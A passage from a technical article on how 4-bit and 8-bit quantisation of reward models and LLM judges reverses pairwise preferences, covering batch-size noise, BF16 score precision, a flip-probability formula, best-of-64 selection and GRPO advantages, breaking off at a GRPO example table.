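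Even with the right template, an extra token can change the score. If the client applies the template and then tokenises the result with default settings, the tokeniser may add a second start token. Some templates also add a marker after the answer to open a new assistant turn, so the head computes the score at that marker instead of at the end of the answer. NVIDIA's example turns this off with `add_generation_prompt=False`. Comparing the token IDs from both runs catches these errors, which could otherwise be mistaken for effects of quantisation.

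A length limit can also remove the end token from which a reward model's score is read. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes this problem in a Mistral-based reward model. Its tokeniser cut long texts from the right and did not put back the end token, even though the setting for adding one was on. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs and a program for testing reward models on such pairs.

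The article began with a user's report that accuracy depended on batch size. On a test set from UltraFeedback, PKU's beaver-7b-v1.0-cost agreed with the preference labels on 42.9% of pairs at batch size 1, 47.6% at 2 and 48.0% at 3. The setup caused part of this variation. After the maintainers switched to the correct chat template, turned off truncation and padded texts on the left, the model's agreement rate stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% at batch sizes from 1 to 20.

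A smaller effect remained even in a model that the article describes as strong and correctly implemented:

| Batch size | Accuracy on 985 prompts | Correct pairs | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 753 | 2.644 |
| 5 | 77.1% | 759 | 2.638 |
| 20 | 77.6% | 764 | 2.631 |

The mean margin hardly changed between batch sizes 1 and 20, but the ranking reversed in at least 11 pairs. More may have reversed, since reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure. The maintainers concluded that errors of 1 to 3% are unavoidable in most results of this kind.

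That is large enough to distort a test of quantisation. Shewale and colleagues found that 4-bit conversion reversed only 1.1 to 1.6% of preferences in their 8B model, though on a different set of pairs. If someone scores the 16-bit model at batch size 1 and the quantised model at batch size 20, the change in batch size alone could produce a difference that large.

Batch size can affect the model's output because GPUs divide long sums differently for different batch sizes. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In BF16, neighbouring values just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually add in 32 bits, which makes each discrepancy far smaller, but the results pass through dozens of layers.

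Newer batch-invariant GPU routines add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but they run more slowly. vLLM offers such a mode for some GPUs and models. It makes scores from repeated runs comparable, but it can't bring a quantised score closer to the 16-bit one. An operator should also confirm that the mode supports the chosen number format.

Without that mode, the simplest precaution is to score the same texts in the same batches with both models. The operator can also score the texts again with the 16-bit model at another batch size and count how many preferences change. If 10 pairs in 1,000 change between batch sizes and 12 change after quantisation, the effect of quantisation is barely distinguishable from that of batch size.

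Scoring a batch of five copies of one text is another useful check. A correct implementation should give all five the same score, or nearly the same. Interconnects found a DeBERTa model whose five scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74 because the batching code was faulty. A GPT-NeoX model returned −1.1133 for all five copies.

### How finely a BF16 score can distinguish answers

Between 16 and 32, the spacing between BF16 values widens to 0.125. Two answers with true scores of 18.20 and 18.30 therefore both round to 18.25, which erases the 0.10 margin between them. Rounding can also widen a margin, as when 18.30 and 18.32 become 18.25 and 18.375 and a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.125. If 64 good answers to one prompt all score between 16 and 20, some must tie, because BF16 has only about 32 values in that range.

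Computing the head in 32 bits avoids this last rounding. The program converts the hidden state and the head's weights to 32 bits, which doesn't change their values, and keeps the product in 32 bits. The four scores in the example then stay distinct. vLLM does this by default for pooling models, while Transformers normally computes the head in the same 16-bit format as the rest of the model.

A 32-bit head gives the score more digits, but it can't remove errors already in the hidden state. The transformer blocks before the head round their results to 16 bits many times, and in a quantised model the 4-bit or 8-bit weights add further error. A 0.02 lead of one response over another may therefore still be noise. Storing an existing BF16 score in a 32-bit file doesn't make it more precise.

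For most pairs, the last rounding is a minor source of error. When two scores are rounded to steps of 0.125, the change in their margin has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Shewale and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.0, roughly twenty times as large, when the 8B Qwen-based model was quantised to NF4. The coarse steps matter mainly when several answers have scores close to the highest.

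The 16-bit and quantised models should use the same head precision, or score differences caused by the software will look like effects of quantisation. The cleanest way to ensure this is to run both models through vLLM. If the reference scores already come from Transformers in BF16, the vLLM setting `--hf-overrides '{"head_dtype": "model"}'` switches the server's head to 16 bits as well. The script should also count exact ties separately, because a pair that tied at 16 bits and has a winner after quantisation is not a reversed preference.

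## How often quantisation reverses a preference

When the original and quantised versions of a reward model run in the same software and score the same texts in the same batches, most of the difference between their scores comes from rounding the weights. A pair of answers flips if the two versions prefer different answers, and churn is the share of pairs that flip. In experiments by Shewale and colleagues, churn depended more on the size of the reward model than on the 4-bit method.

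### Eight reward models and 2,985 pairs

Shewale and colleagues tested eight scalar reward models. Six are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on Qwen3 or Llama-3.2, and two are from the GRM series, which uses a different training recipe. The team converted every model to NF4, to FP4 and to INT4 with round-to-nearest (RTN). They also converted the Skywork models to INT4 with GPTQ. Both INT4 methods used groups of 128 weights. The team compared each of the 30 conversions with the same model in BF16.

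The test pairs came from RewardBench, which counts the chosen answer in each pair as correct. The table gives the churn for every conversion.

| Reward model | NF4 | FP4 | RTN | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83% | 12.26% | 12.33% | 7.67% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-1B | 3.99% | 6.97% | 7.04% | 9.18% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.58% | 5.43% | 6.20% | 4.49% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.38% | 3.55% | 3.02% | 2.85% |
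| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 1.24% | 1.91% | 2.28% | 1.78% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 1.21% | 1.41% | 1.61% | 1.11% |
| GRM, Gemma-2-2B | 2.95% | 4.56% | 4.99% | not tested |
| GRM, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.68% | 3.62% | 3.85% | not tested |

NF4 flipped the fewest pairs on seven of the eight models. FP4, the default in Transformers, flipped more pairs than NF4 on every model and nearly twice as many on the smallest. On the 8B model, the four methods are hard to distinguish. GPTQ flipped only 33 pairs, or 1.11% (95% confidence interval 0.74% to 1.54%).

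Churn reached 12 to 13% in the benchmark's LLMBar subsets, where the worse answer is written to look like the better one, but stayed in the low single digits on easy chat questions. It is therefore likely to be higher than the benchmark averages for users who compare only closely matched answers, and lower for those who mostly separate good answers from obvious failures.

### Why accuracy hides most of the flips

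The usual check on a quantised reward model is whether its benchmark accuracy has dropped. A harmful flip turns a correct preference into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. With n pairs,

change in accuracy = (helpful − harmful) / n, and churn = (helpful + harmful) / n.

Accuracy is a net count, in which flips in opposite directions cancel, while churn is a gross count.

| Reward model | Quantiser | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful | Helpful | Churn |
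|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | RTN | 87.54% | 82.58% | 258 | 110 | 12.33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 60 | 59 | 3.99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 88.41% | 84.19% | 200 | 74 | 9.18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RTN | 93.20% | 92.86% | 50 | 40 | 3.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | 95.08% | 94.97% | 18 | 15 | 1.11% |

Llama-3.2-1B with NF4 is the extreme case. Its accuracy fell by 0.03 points, or one pair, while 119 preferences changed. Shewale and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether harmful and helpful flips were equally likely, and got a p-value of 1.00. This means the flips were balanced, but a model with no flips would also pass the test.

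Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculated how much two models with equal accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both are right on 60% of questions, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. By the same reasoning, two equally accurate versions of a reward model can disagree on a share of answer pairs up to twice their error rate. If both score 88.4%, they could disagree on up to 23% of pairs.

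Llama-3.2-1B started with about 2,639 correct preferences and 346 wrong ones. NF4 flipped 2.3% of the correct ones and 17% of the wrong ones, so the losses and gains nearly cancelled out. Wrong preferences flip more easily largely because a reward model tends to make its mistakes on pairs it scores almost equally, where a small change in either score is enough to reverse the preference.

Harmful and helpful flips don't always cancel out. On Qwen3-0.6B, RTN flipped about 10% of the correct preferences and 30% of the wrong ones, which produced 148 more harmful flips than helpful ones and lowered accuracy by 5 points. A large drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence of damage, but a small drop is a poor measure of how many preferences changed.

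### The chance that one pair flips

Shewale and colleagues predict flips from the 16-bit margin m. They model the change in margin, ε, as normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that does not depend on m.

If m is positive, the preference flips when ε falls below −m. Dividing by σ turns ε into a standard normal variable, so the probability is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that such a variable falls below x. If m is negative, the preference flips when ε rises above |m|. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability has the same form, and both cases give

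P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ).

The formula's only parameter is the noise scale σ, which is the standard deviation, across pairs, of the quantised margin minus the 16-bit margin. Measuring σ doesn't require counting flips, so the formula predicts flips without being fitted to them.

With NF4, σ was 1.31 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.92 for Qwen3-8B. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| 16-bit margin | Qwen3-0.6B, σ = 1.31 | Qwen3-8B, σ = 0.92 |
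|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 29% |
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.06% |

For the smaller model, a margin of 1 is 0.76 noise scales from zero, so the probability of a flip is Φ(−0.76), or about 22%. The probability is this high even though a margin of 1 is a fairly clear preference, equivalent to 73% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted churn on a whole dataset is the average of the flip probabilities for its pairs. For example, four pairs with margins of 0.5, 1, 3 and 8 have flip probabilities of 35%, 22%, 1% and practically 0, which average about 15%.

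These values of σ come from RewardBench pairs pooled with comparisons between correct and deliberately misleading solutions to mathematics problems. On RewardBench alone, σ for the small model was about 1.58, which raises the flip probability from 22% to 26% at a margin of 1 and from 1% to 3% at a margin of 3. The noise scale evidently depends on the texts as well as the model, so a value measured on chat answers may be wrong for code.

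Pairs with margins below 2σ form a near-tie band, which Shewale and colleagues call the "vulnerability window". For Qwen3-0.6B with NF4, the band covers margins up to 2.62. It contained a quarter of the pooled comparisons but 97.7% of the flips. Across all 30 conversions, it contained between 89% and 100% of flips.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Flips become rarer as the margin grows, at roughly the rate the formula predicts, and when the margins are divided by σ, the curves for the six Skywork models under NF4 nearly coincide. But the formula overestimates the number of flips. Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted churn on the other half, and the prediction was too high for all 30 scalar conversions. With NF4, predicted churn was 11.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.2% for the Llama-based 3B Skywork model, while actual churn was 7.5% and 2.1%, respectively.

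They don't explain this. One possible cause is that the errors don't follow a normal distribution. In all 16 conversions for which they report the shape of the error distribution, extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. A few very large changes can inflate σ, so that most margins move less than σ suggests and the formula overestimates the risk of reversal for an ordinary pair.

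That explanation can't be complete, because the formula overestimates mainly the harmful flips. In one test on pooled comparisons from Qwen3-0.6B with NF4, it predicted 133 harmful flips (from right to wrong), but there were 82. It predicted 57 helpful flips (from wrong to right), and there were 58. So at a given margin, a correct preference seems less likely to flip than a wrong one. The formula can't account for this because it assumes that the noise is the same for every pair.

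30 results support using the formula as a pessimistic estimate for a scalar model, but there is no proof that it is one. The formula also estimates only the total and guarantees nothing about any one pair.

### Margins that shrink

Quantisation can also scale margins down. Shewale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in margin against the original margin on the mathematics comparisons. For Qwen3-0.6B with RTN, the slope was −0.41, so a margin of 3 became 1.77 on average, which lowers the Bradley-Terry probability from 95% to 85%.

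Shrinkage on its own never flips a preference, because multiplying a positive number by 0.59 leaves it positive. It does bring the margin closer to zero, where the random part of the error can push it across. The effect was strongest with RTN on small models:

| Reward model | Slope with NF4 | Slope with RTN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.09 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.09 | −0.20 |
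| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.05 | −0.03 |

Adding shrinkage to the noise formula did not reliably improve its predictions. Shewale and colleagues fitted a version with a scaling factor and a constant shift, then compared it with the simple formula on held-out data. The longer formula was more accurate in 17 of 30 cases, barely better than chance. For Qwen3-0.6B with RTN, where shrinkage was largest, the simple formula predicted 216 harmful flips and the longer one predicted 268, but only 171 occurred.

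Shrinkage may predict flips better in other settings. According to *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama report in a preprint that quantisation shrinks decision margins roughly in proportion to their size, and that the fitted shrinkage predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of one percentage point.

For a reward model, shrinkage matters most when the size of the score counts as well as its order, as in reinforcement learning.

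### Why larger models flip less

Shewale and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of quantiser, although they write the opposite. With any one quantiser, the 0.6B model flipped between 5.6 and 8.7 times as many pairs as the 8B model. On any one Skywork model, the worst quantiser flipped at most 2.3 times as many pairs as the best.

Quantisation reverses fewer of the 8B model's preferences mainly because the model separates good answers from bad ones more widely, so the same amount of noise changes fewer of its decisions. From the 0.6B to the 8B Qwen-based model under NF4, σ fell by only about a third, but the ratio of σ to the spread of the model's own margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10, so the spread must have more than doubled. The near-tie band shrank from 24.9% of the pooled comparisons to 7.0%.

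This also explains why σ is a poor guide when comparing different families. The GRM model based on Gemma 2 had a σ of 0.49 on RewardBench, half that of the 8B Skywork model, yet it flipped more than twice as many pairs because its margins are small too. Across the conversions, churn correlated more strongly with the share of pairs in the near-tie band (0.96) than with σ (0.78).

It is unclear whether churn keeps falling above 8B. With NF4, most of the improvement came by 4B, where churn was 1.24%, compared with 1.21% at 8B. RTN and GPTQ still improved from 4B to 8B.

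### GPTQ on the 1B model

GPTQ departs from the pattern only on Llama-3.2-1B, where it reversed the preference in 9.18% of pairs. That is more than plain rounding (RTN) reversed on the same model (7.04%) and more than GPTQ reversed on the smaller 0.6B model. GPTQ also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 1.5 for RTN, even though its error in the layer outputs was only about a third of RTN's.

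The two-weight example showed how accurate outputs can still give an inaccurate margin. But Shewale and colleagues checked the errors of only the first eight linear layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 blocks with seven such layers each, so they checked only the first block and one layer of the second, and GPTQ may have gone wrong in the layers they didn't check.

The base model may be partly responsible. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues quantised the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points with a 4-bit conversion they label GPTQ, 5.7 with AWQ and 0.07 with FP8. On the 3B version, it fell by only 1.8 points with GPTQ and 1.7 with AWQ. This fits the idea that Llama-3.2-1B is unusually fragile at 4 bits, though they made the 1B model's GPTQ conversion with AutoRound, which has its own way of choosing the rounding.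 They didn't test RTN, so their results can't show whether GPTQ is worse than plain rounding on this model.

A single conversion is weak evidence, since another calibration sample might have given a different churn. But this case does show that a more sophisticated quantiser is not always the safer choice for a reward model.

### Generative judges

Shewale and colleagues also tested three chat models as judges on the same pairs, and measured the margin as the difference between the "A" and "B" logits.

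| Judge | Quantiser | Pairs in near-tie band | Predicted churn | Actual churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | NF4 | 22.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RTN | 33.3% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | NF4 | 48.0% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | RTN | 54.5% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | NF4 | 80.7% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | RTN | 89.9% | 23.6% | 37.6% |

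The language-model judges changed their verdicts far more often than scalar models of similar size. The 7B Qwen judge changed 4.8% of its verdicts with NF4, four times the rate of the 8B scalar model. With RTN it changed 6.4%, but its accuracy rose by 0.07 points because 96 of the changes corrected errors and 94 introduced them. The judges are general chat models with no special training for judging, and they were less accurate before quantisation (84% for the 7B Qwen judge, against 95% for the 8B reward model). A language model trained to judge might change fewer verdicts, but the experiments didn't include one.

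After quantisation with RTN, the 3B judge disagreed with its 16-bit version on 38% of pairs. Two versions that chose at random would disagree on half. The 16-bit version was already a weak judge, choosing correctly on only 67% of pairs.

For judges, the noise formula predicted too few flips in two of the six cases, including by 14 percentage points for the 3B judge with RTN, so it can't be relied on as an upper bound. Judges sometimes flipped on margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a normal distribution predicts almost no flips.

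All of this concerns verdicts read directly from the logits. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, quantisation can change an early word, which can change the reasoning that follows. Quantisation could therefore reverse more preferences in these judges than in those that give a one-token verdict, but this is an inference from how such judges work.

### What these results rest on

The paper by Shewale and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They disclose that Anthropic's language model Claude drafted the text, wrote the analysis code and proposed several of the experiments. They say they ran the experiments and checked every number themselves. They have released the scores and the scripts that compute the tables, so the results are easier to check than most.

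Some of the lowest figures may be partly noise from other sources, such as the batch-size effect that Interconnects measured. Shewale and colleagues ran everything on a single H100, which rules out hardware differences, but they don't report how often the 16-bit models' preferences changed with batch size. The smallest model's churn of 7 to 12% is far too high for such noise to explain.

Shewale and colleagues' scalar results also don't cover the cases in which quantisation is most useful. An 8B reward model already fits on a 24 GB card at 16 bits. The people who most need a smaller format have models of 27B or 70B, and often prefer 8 bits to 4. The study tested no model above 8B, no 8-bit format and no AWQ conversion. The evidence for those comes from other kinds of model, so applying it to reward models is an inference.

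### Eight bits instead of four

The closest comparison is with decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list, for example to identify which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each is a language model with an extra head that scores the options, so its structure resembles a scalar reward model's. They counted how many of 2,400 decisions changed after quantisation, always comparing with BF16 in the same serving program.

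| Format | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit weights) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| FP8 (W8A8) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| Q4_K_M (roughly 4-bit weights) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| NVFP4 (W4A4) | 5.79% | 5.67% |

Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are formats of llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers. The other two ran in vLLM.

Eight-bit formats changed between a seventh and a third as many decisions as 4-bit formats in the same program. If reward models behave similarly, an 8B model that flips 1.1 to 1.6% of pairs at 4 bits would flip roughly 0.2 to 0.6% at 8 bits. This guess suggests an effect too small to separate from ordinary server noise without care. Blagojevich and Sunderland also found that restarting the server or changing the program, batch size or GPU routine, without changing the number format, altered up to 0.92% of decisions.

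Restarting llama.cpp gave identical results on every record, so quantisation caused the few changes seen with Q8_0 (21 and 25 decisions). FP8 changed more decisions, which makes sense because it also rounds the activations and has coarser steps for most weights. The flips cancelled out, as they do in reward models. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, Q8_0 made 83 of the 9B model's decisions worse and 82 better.

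Here too, the flips were mostly on close decisions. The 27B model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of the questions, and these accounted for 99% of the Q8_0 flips and 97% of the FP8 flips. Of the 19,233 decisions on which the 27B model was at least 90% confident, neither 8-bit format changed any, and NVFP4 changed 28.

This is a company preprint on one family of models and one type of machine, but the team wrote down its predictions before analysing the results and reported the ones that failed, including the prediction that FP8 would be no worse than a server restart.

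Translation metrics offer another comparison. xCOMET is a neural network that scores the quality of translations, much as a scalar reward model scores responses, though it builds on an encoder, a type of network that doesn't generate text. In *xCOMET-lite*, Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues (2024) quantised both versions of xCOMET and measured how well the scores still matched human ratings. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of translations that the metric and the raters rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table gives averages over three language pairs.

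| Bits | Method | 3.5B, with reference | 10.7B, with reference | 3.5B, without | 10.7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 32 | none | 0.421 | 0.433 | 0.378 | 0.385 |
| 8 | GPTQ | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.379 | 0.385 |
| 8 | LLM.int8() | 0.416 | 0.428 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| 4 | NF4 | 0.405 | 0.429 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| 3 | GPTQ | 0.408 | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.378 |

"With reference" means that the metric also received a human translation, which makes scoring easier. "Without reference" is closer to what a reward model does.

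The losses are small even at 3 bits. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.421 means agreement with the raters on 71.1% of pairs, and 0.405 means 70.3%. But like accuracy, these are net figures, in which flips from right to wrong cancel flips from wrong to right. Larionov and colleagues didn't compare the quantised scores with the original ones, so thousands of rankings may have changed undetected. Their results make it plausible that a quantised reward model keeps its overall quality at 8 bits, but they don't show how many of its preferences stay the same.

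In tests on text generators, 8-bit quantisation mostly caused small average losses. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.13 points on one set of six benchmarks with either FP8 or SmoothQuant. On a second, harder set, it lost 0.69 points with FP8 and 0.54 with SmoothQuant. Some larger models lost more. With SmoothQuant, the 405B model lost 2.4 points on the first set and 12.1 on the second. With 8-bit GPTQ, the 70B model lost 0.6 and 3.8. Operators therefore have some reason to check a very large reward model more closely if they quantise it to INT8 rather than FP8.

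Rababah and colleagues report a misleadingly high "decision flip rate" of at least 31.8% for every quantised model they tested, including those at 8 bits. They subtract from 100% the share of questions that the original and quantised models both answered correctly, so every question that both got wrong counts as a flip. For Mistral-7B at about 6 bits, which had the 31.8% rate, only 15.4% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse.

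Even that is probably too high. Mistral's accuracy on this test, a set of school science questions, fell from 80.8% to 71.0% at 8 bits and then stayed at about 71% down to 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 17 points at 8 bits, whereas Lee and colleagues found no loss when they tested 8-bit versions of its chat model on similar questions. A sudden drop at the mildest setting, followed by a plateau, suggests that Rababah and colleagues tested the original models under different conditions from the quantised ones. Their argument about equal accuracy is arithmetic, so it still holds, but their flip rates shouldn't be applied to reward models.

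### Models above 8 billion parameters

Churn fell with size in the Skywork models, and some of the indirect evidence suggests that this trend might extend to 27B and 70B. With a reference translation, the 10.7B version of xCOMET degraded less than the 3.5B version at 3 and 4 bits. On Lee and colleagues' first set of benchmarks, 4-bit AWQ lowered Llama-3.1's average score by 1.8 points at 8B and 0.06 at 70B.

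For the decision models, the effect of size depended on the format. On the full set of questions, the 27B model changed more decisions than the 9B model with NVFP4 (1,502 against 1,426) and with both 8-bit formats, but fewer with Q4_K_M (1,000 against 1,108). The 27B model was also more sensitive to changes unrelated to quantisation, which partly explains its higher counts.

The two results may both hold because churn depends on how clearly a model separates the options, and size helps only as far as it improves that separation. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 87.5% to 95.1% between the 0.6B and 8B Qwen-based reward models, but only from 82.2% to 83.7% between the two decision models. If so, a 70B reward model that separates the options in a user's own data much more clearly than an 8B model should reverse fewer preferences, but one that is only a little better may not. Size alone is therefore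 not a good reason to assume that a model is safe at 4 bits.

AWQ raises a similar difficulty because its results on text generators are good but uneven. On the same benchmarks, Lee and colleagues reported that AWQ lost 1.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, while GPTQ lost 1.3 or 2.3 points depending on the program used for the conversion, so the program mattered as much as the method. AWQ might well flip fewer preferences than GPTQ on a fragile model like Llama-3.2-1B, where it lost less accuracy, but that too is an inference from accuracy.

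### Long inputs

Reward models increasingly have to score long reports, large pieces of code and records of an AI agent's work. RewardBench consists mostly of short texts, and quantisation can do more damage to a model's judgement of long ones.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 text generators with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some tasks required the model to find a fact or check a claim about a whole novel in inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Others required long answers. Averaged over all tasks, scores fell by less than 1 point with each 8-bit method (FP8 and GPTQ). At 4 bits, they fell by 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4.

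Some losses are far larger than average. NF4 cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 59 points on a task that involved finding facts in long texts in 26 languages. Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same task. Losses at 4 bits grew with the length of the input and were generally larger in languages other than English.

This matters for the choice of format because NF4 looked like the best 4-bit method on RewardBench. If reward models inherit the weakness, a user who picks NF4 because of its results on short chat pairs could get a much less reliable scorer for long documents. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward is an obvious model to test because it is based on Llama-3.1-70B. However, scoring an answer is a different task from finding one fact in 128,000 tokens, and a reward model may need less precision to detect that a long report is bad than to locate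 a single line in it.

The same trend was weaker in the decision models. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared the longest quarter of their inputs with the shortest. The share of changed decisions was 0.35 points higher for the long inputs with FP8, and about 1.2 points higher with both 4-bit formats. On their private business data, the 16-bit model's confidence explained the extra flips better than length did. Long inputs may be risky partly because they tend to be harder cases, with smaller margins before quantisation.

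## What changed scores do to answer selection and training

In best-of-N sampling, a reversed preference between two poor answers has no effect, but a reversal that changes the top-ranked answer changes the text the user receives. In training, every score can affect what the model learns, and an error at one step influences the answers that the reward model scores later.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

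Shewale and colleagues took 1,000 mathematics problems, half from MATH-500 (competition problems) and half from GSM8K (school problems), and sampled 64 candidate solutions to each. For each of six pairs of reward model and quantiser, the 16-bit and quantised versions of the model then selected one solution from the same 64 candidates.

| Reward model | Quantiser | Different winner | Different winner, no tie | Different final answer | Accuracy lost, in points (95% interval) |
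|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | RTN | 82.1% | 65.7% | 9.6% | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | NF4 | 66.2% | 47.7% | 7.1% | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.2) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 61.4% | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.7 (−0.5 to 1.9) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 50.3% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |
| GRM, Gemma-2-2B | RTN | 28.9% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |
| GRM, Gemma-2-2B | NF4 | 21.1% | 14.6% | 2.6% | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.7) |

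The "no tie" column leaves out cases where either version had a tie for first place, since the tie-breaking rule may have decided those.

These rates are far higher than the reversal rates for pairs. NF4 reversed 4% of RewardBench preferences in the Llama-based 1B model but changed the untied winner on 34.5% of problems. The winner has to outscore 63 other candidates, and the runner-up's score is usually very close. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the top two is 0.73 standard deviations with 4 candidates, 0.48 with 16 and 0.38 with 64. The candidates also come from one generator and answer one problem, so they resemble each other more than the chosen and rejected answers in a benchmark do.

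Most of the changes made no difference to the result. With NF4 on the 1B model, 90.7% of the new winners gave the same final answer as the old ones. Where the two versions disagreed, the 16-bit 8B Skywork model preferred the original's choice 49.7% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. (It belongs to the same family, so it isn't an independent referee.)

Mathematics is a forgiving test because hundreds of different texts can end in the same number. Final answers changed on 7.2% of MATH-500 problems and 1.8% of GSM8K problems. In an essay or a piece of medical advice, the whole text is the answer. A best-of-64 system for such tasks might return a different text about as often as it does in mathematics, and these results can't show whether the replacements would be as good.

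It is also unclear how much accuracy the quantised models lost. With 64 candidates, all six intervals include zero. Across four values of N, four of the 24 intervals exclude zero, all in favour of the 16-bit model, by 0.33 to 1.03 points. Three of those four came from the same pair. A loss of about a point for the smallest models therefore seems plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or to show that the versions are equally good.

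### Persuasive wrong answers

In a second, harder experiment, each reward model ranked one correct solution and three wrong ones for each of 1,260 problems. A 7-billion-parameter language model had written the wrong solutions to be persuasive. A program checked every final answer. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a wrong solution first.

| Reward model | 16-bit | RTN | NF4 | GPTQ |
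|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 5.9% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-1B | 6.8% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.2% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| GRM, Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 16.5% | 14.4% | not tested |
| GRM, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.0% | 10.0% | 8.3% | not tested |

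Across the four Skywork models below 8B, RTN caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. This is the clearest evidence of damage in the study, but the 0.6B model accounts for 58 of the 92 extra harmful flips, and the 3B model for only 2. The 8B model barely changed.

NF4 had the opposite effect on the GRM models. It made them harder to fool, causing 41 helpful flips and 13 harmful ones. Of two generative judges, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the wrong solution more often under NF4, and Mistral-7B preferred it less often.

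The GRM result is hard to explain as random noise. Both models ranked the correct solution first on most problems, so noise centred on zero should have caused at least as many harmful flips as helpful ones. Shewale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in margin for the Gemma-based model. The line included a constant shift of 0.41σ towards the correct solution, separate from any shrinkage, so part of the error on these texts had a consistent direction.

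Quantisation did less damage when a stronger model wrote the wrong answers, although it was expected to do more. Shewale and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write wrong solutions and kept the three most attractive for each problem. Over 1,540 problems, no reward model got significantly worse after quantisation. They attribute this to the best wrong solutions already beating the correct one in the 16-bit model, which left few correct choices for quantisation to overturn. If that is right, quantisation poses the greatest risk to users whose wrong answers score close to the correct one but still below it.

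### What GRPO does with a perturbed score

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several of its answers to each prompt, compares their scores and makes the better ones more likely. The strength of the push on answer i is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

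Most programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Here is what happens to a group of four answers:

| Change to the scores | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.39, 0.28, −0.28, −1.39 |
| All fall by 0.4 | 1.6, 0.6, 0.1, −0.9 | 1.39, 0.28, −0.28, −1.39 |
| All shrink to 0.62 of their size | 1.24, 0.62, 0.31, −0.31 | 1.39, 0.28, −0.28, −1.39 |
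| Each has its own error | 1.7, 1.6, 0.5, −0.4 | 0.99, 0.87, −0.41, −1.45 |

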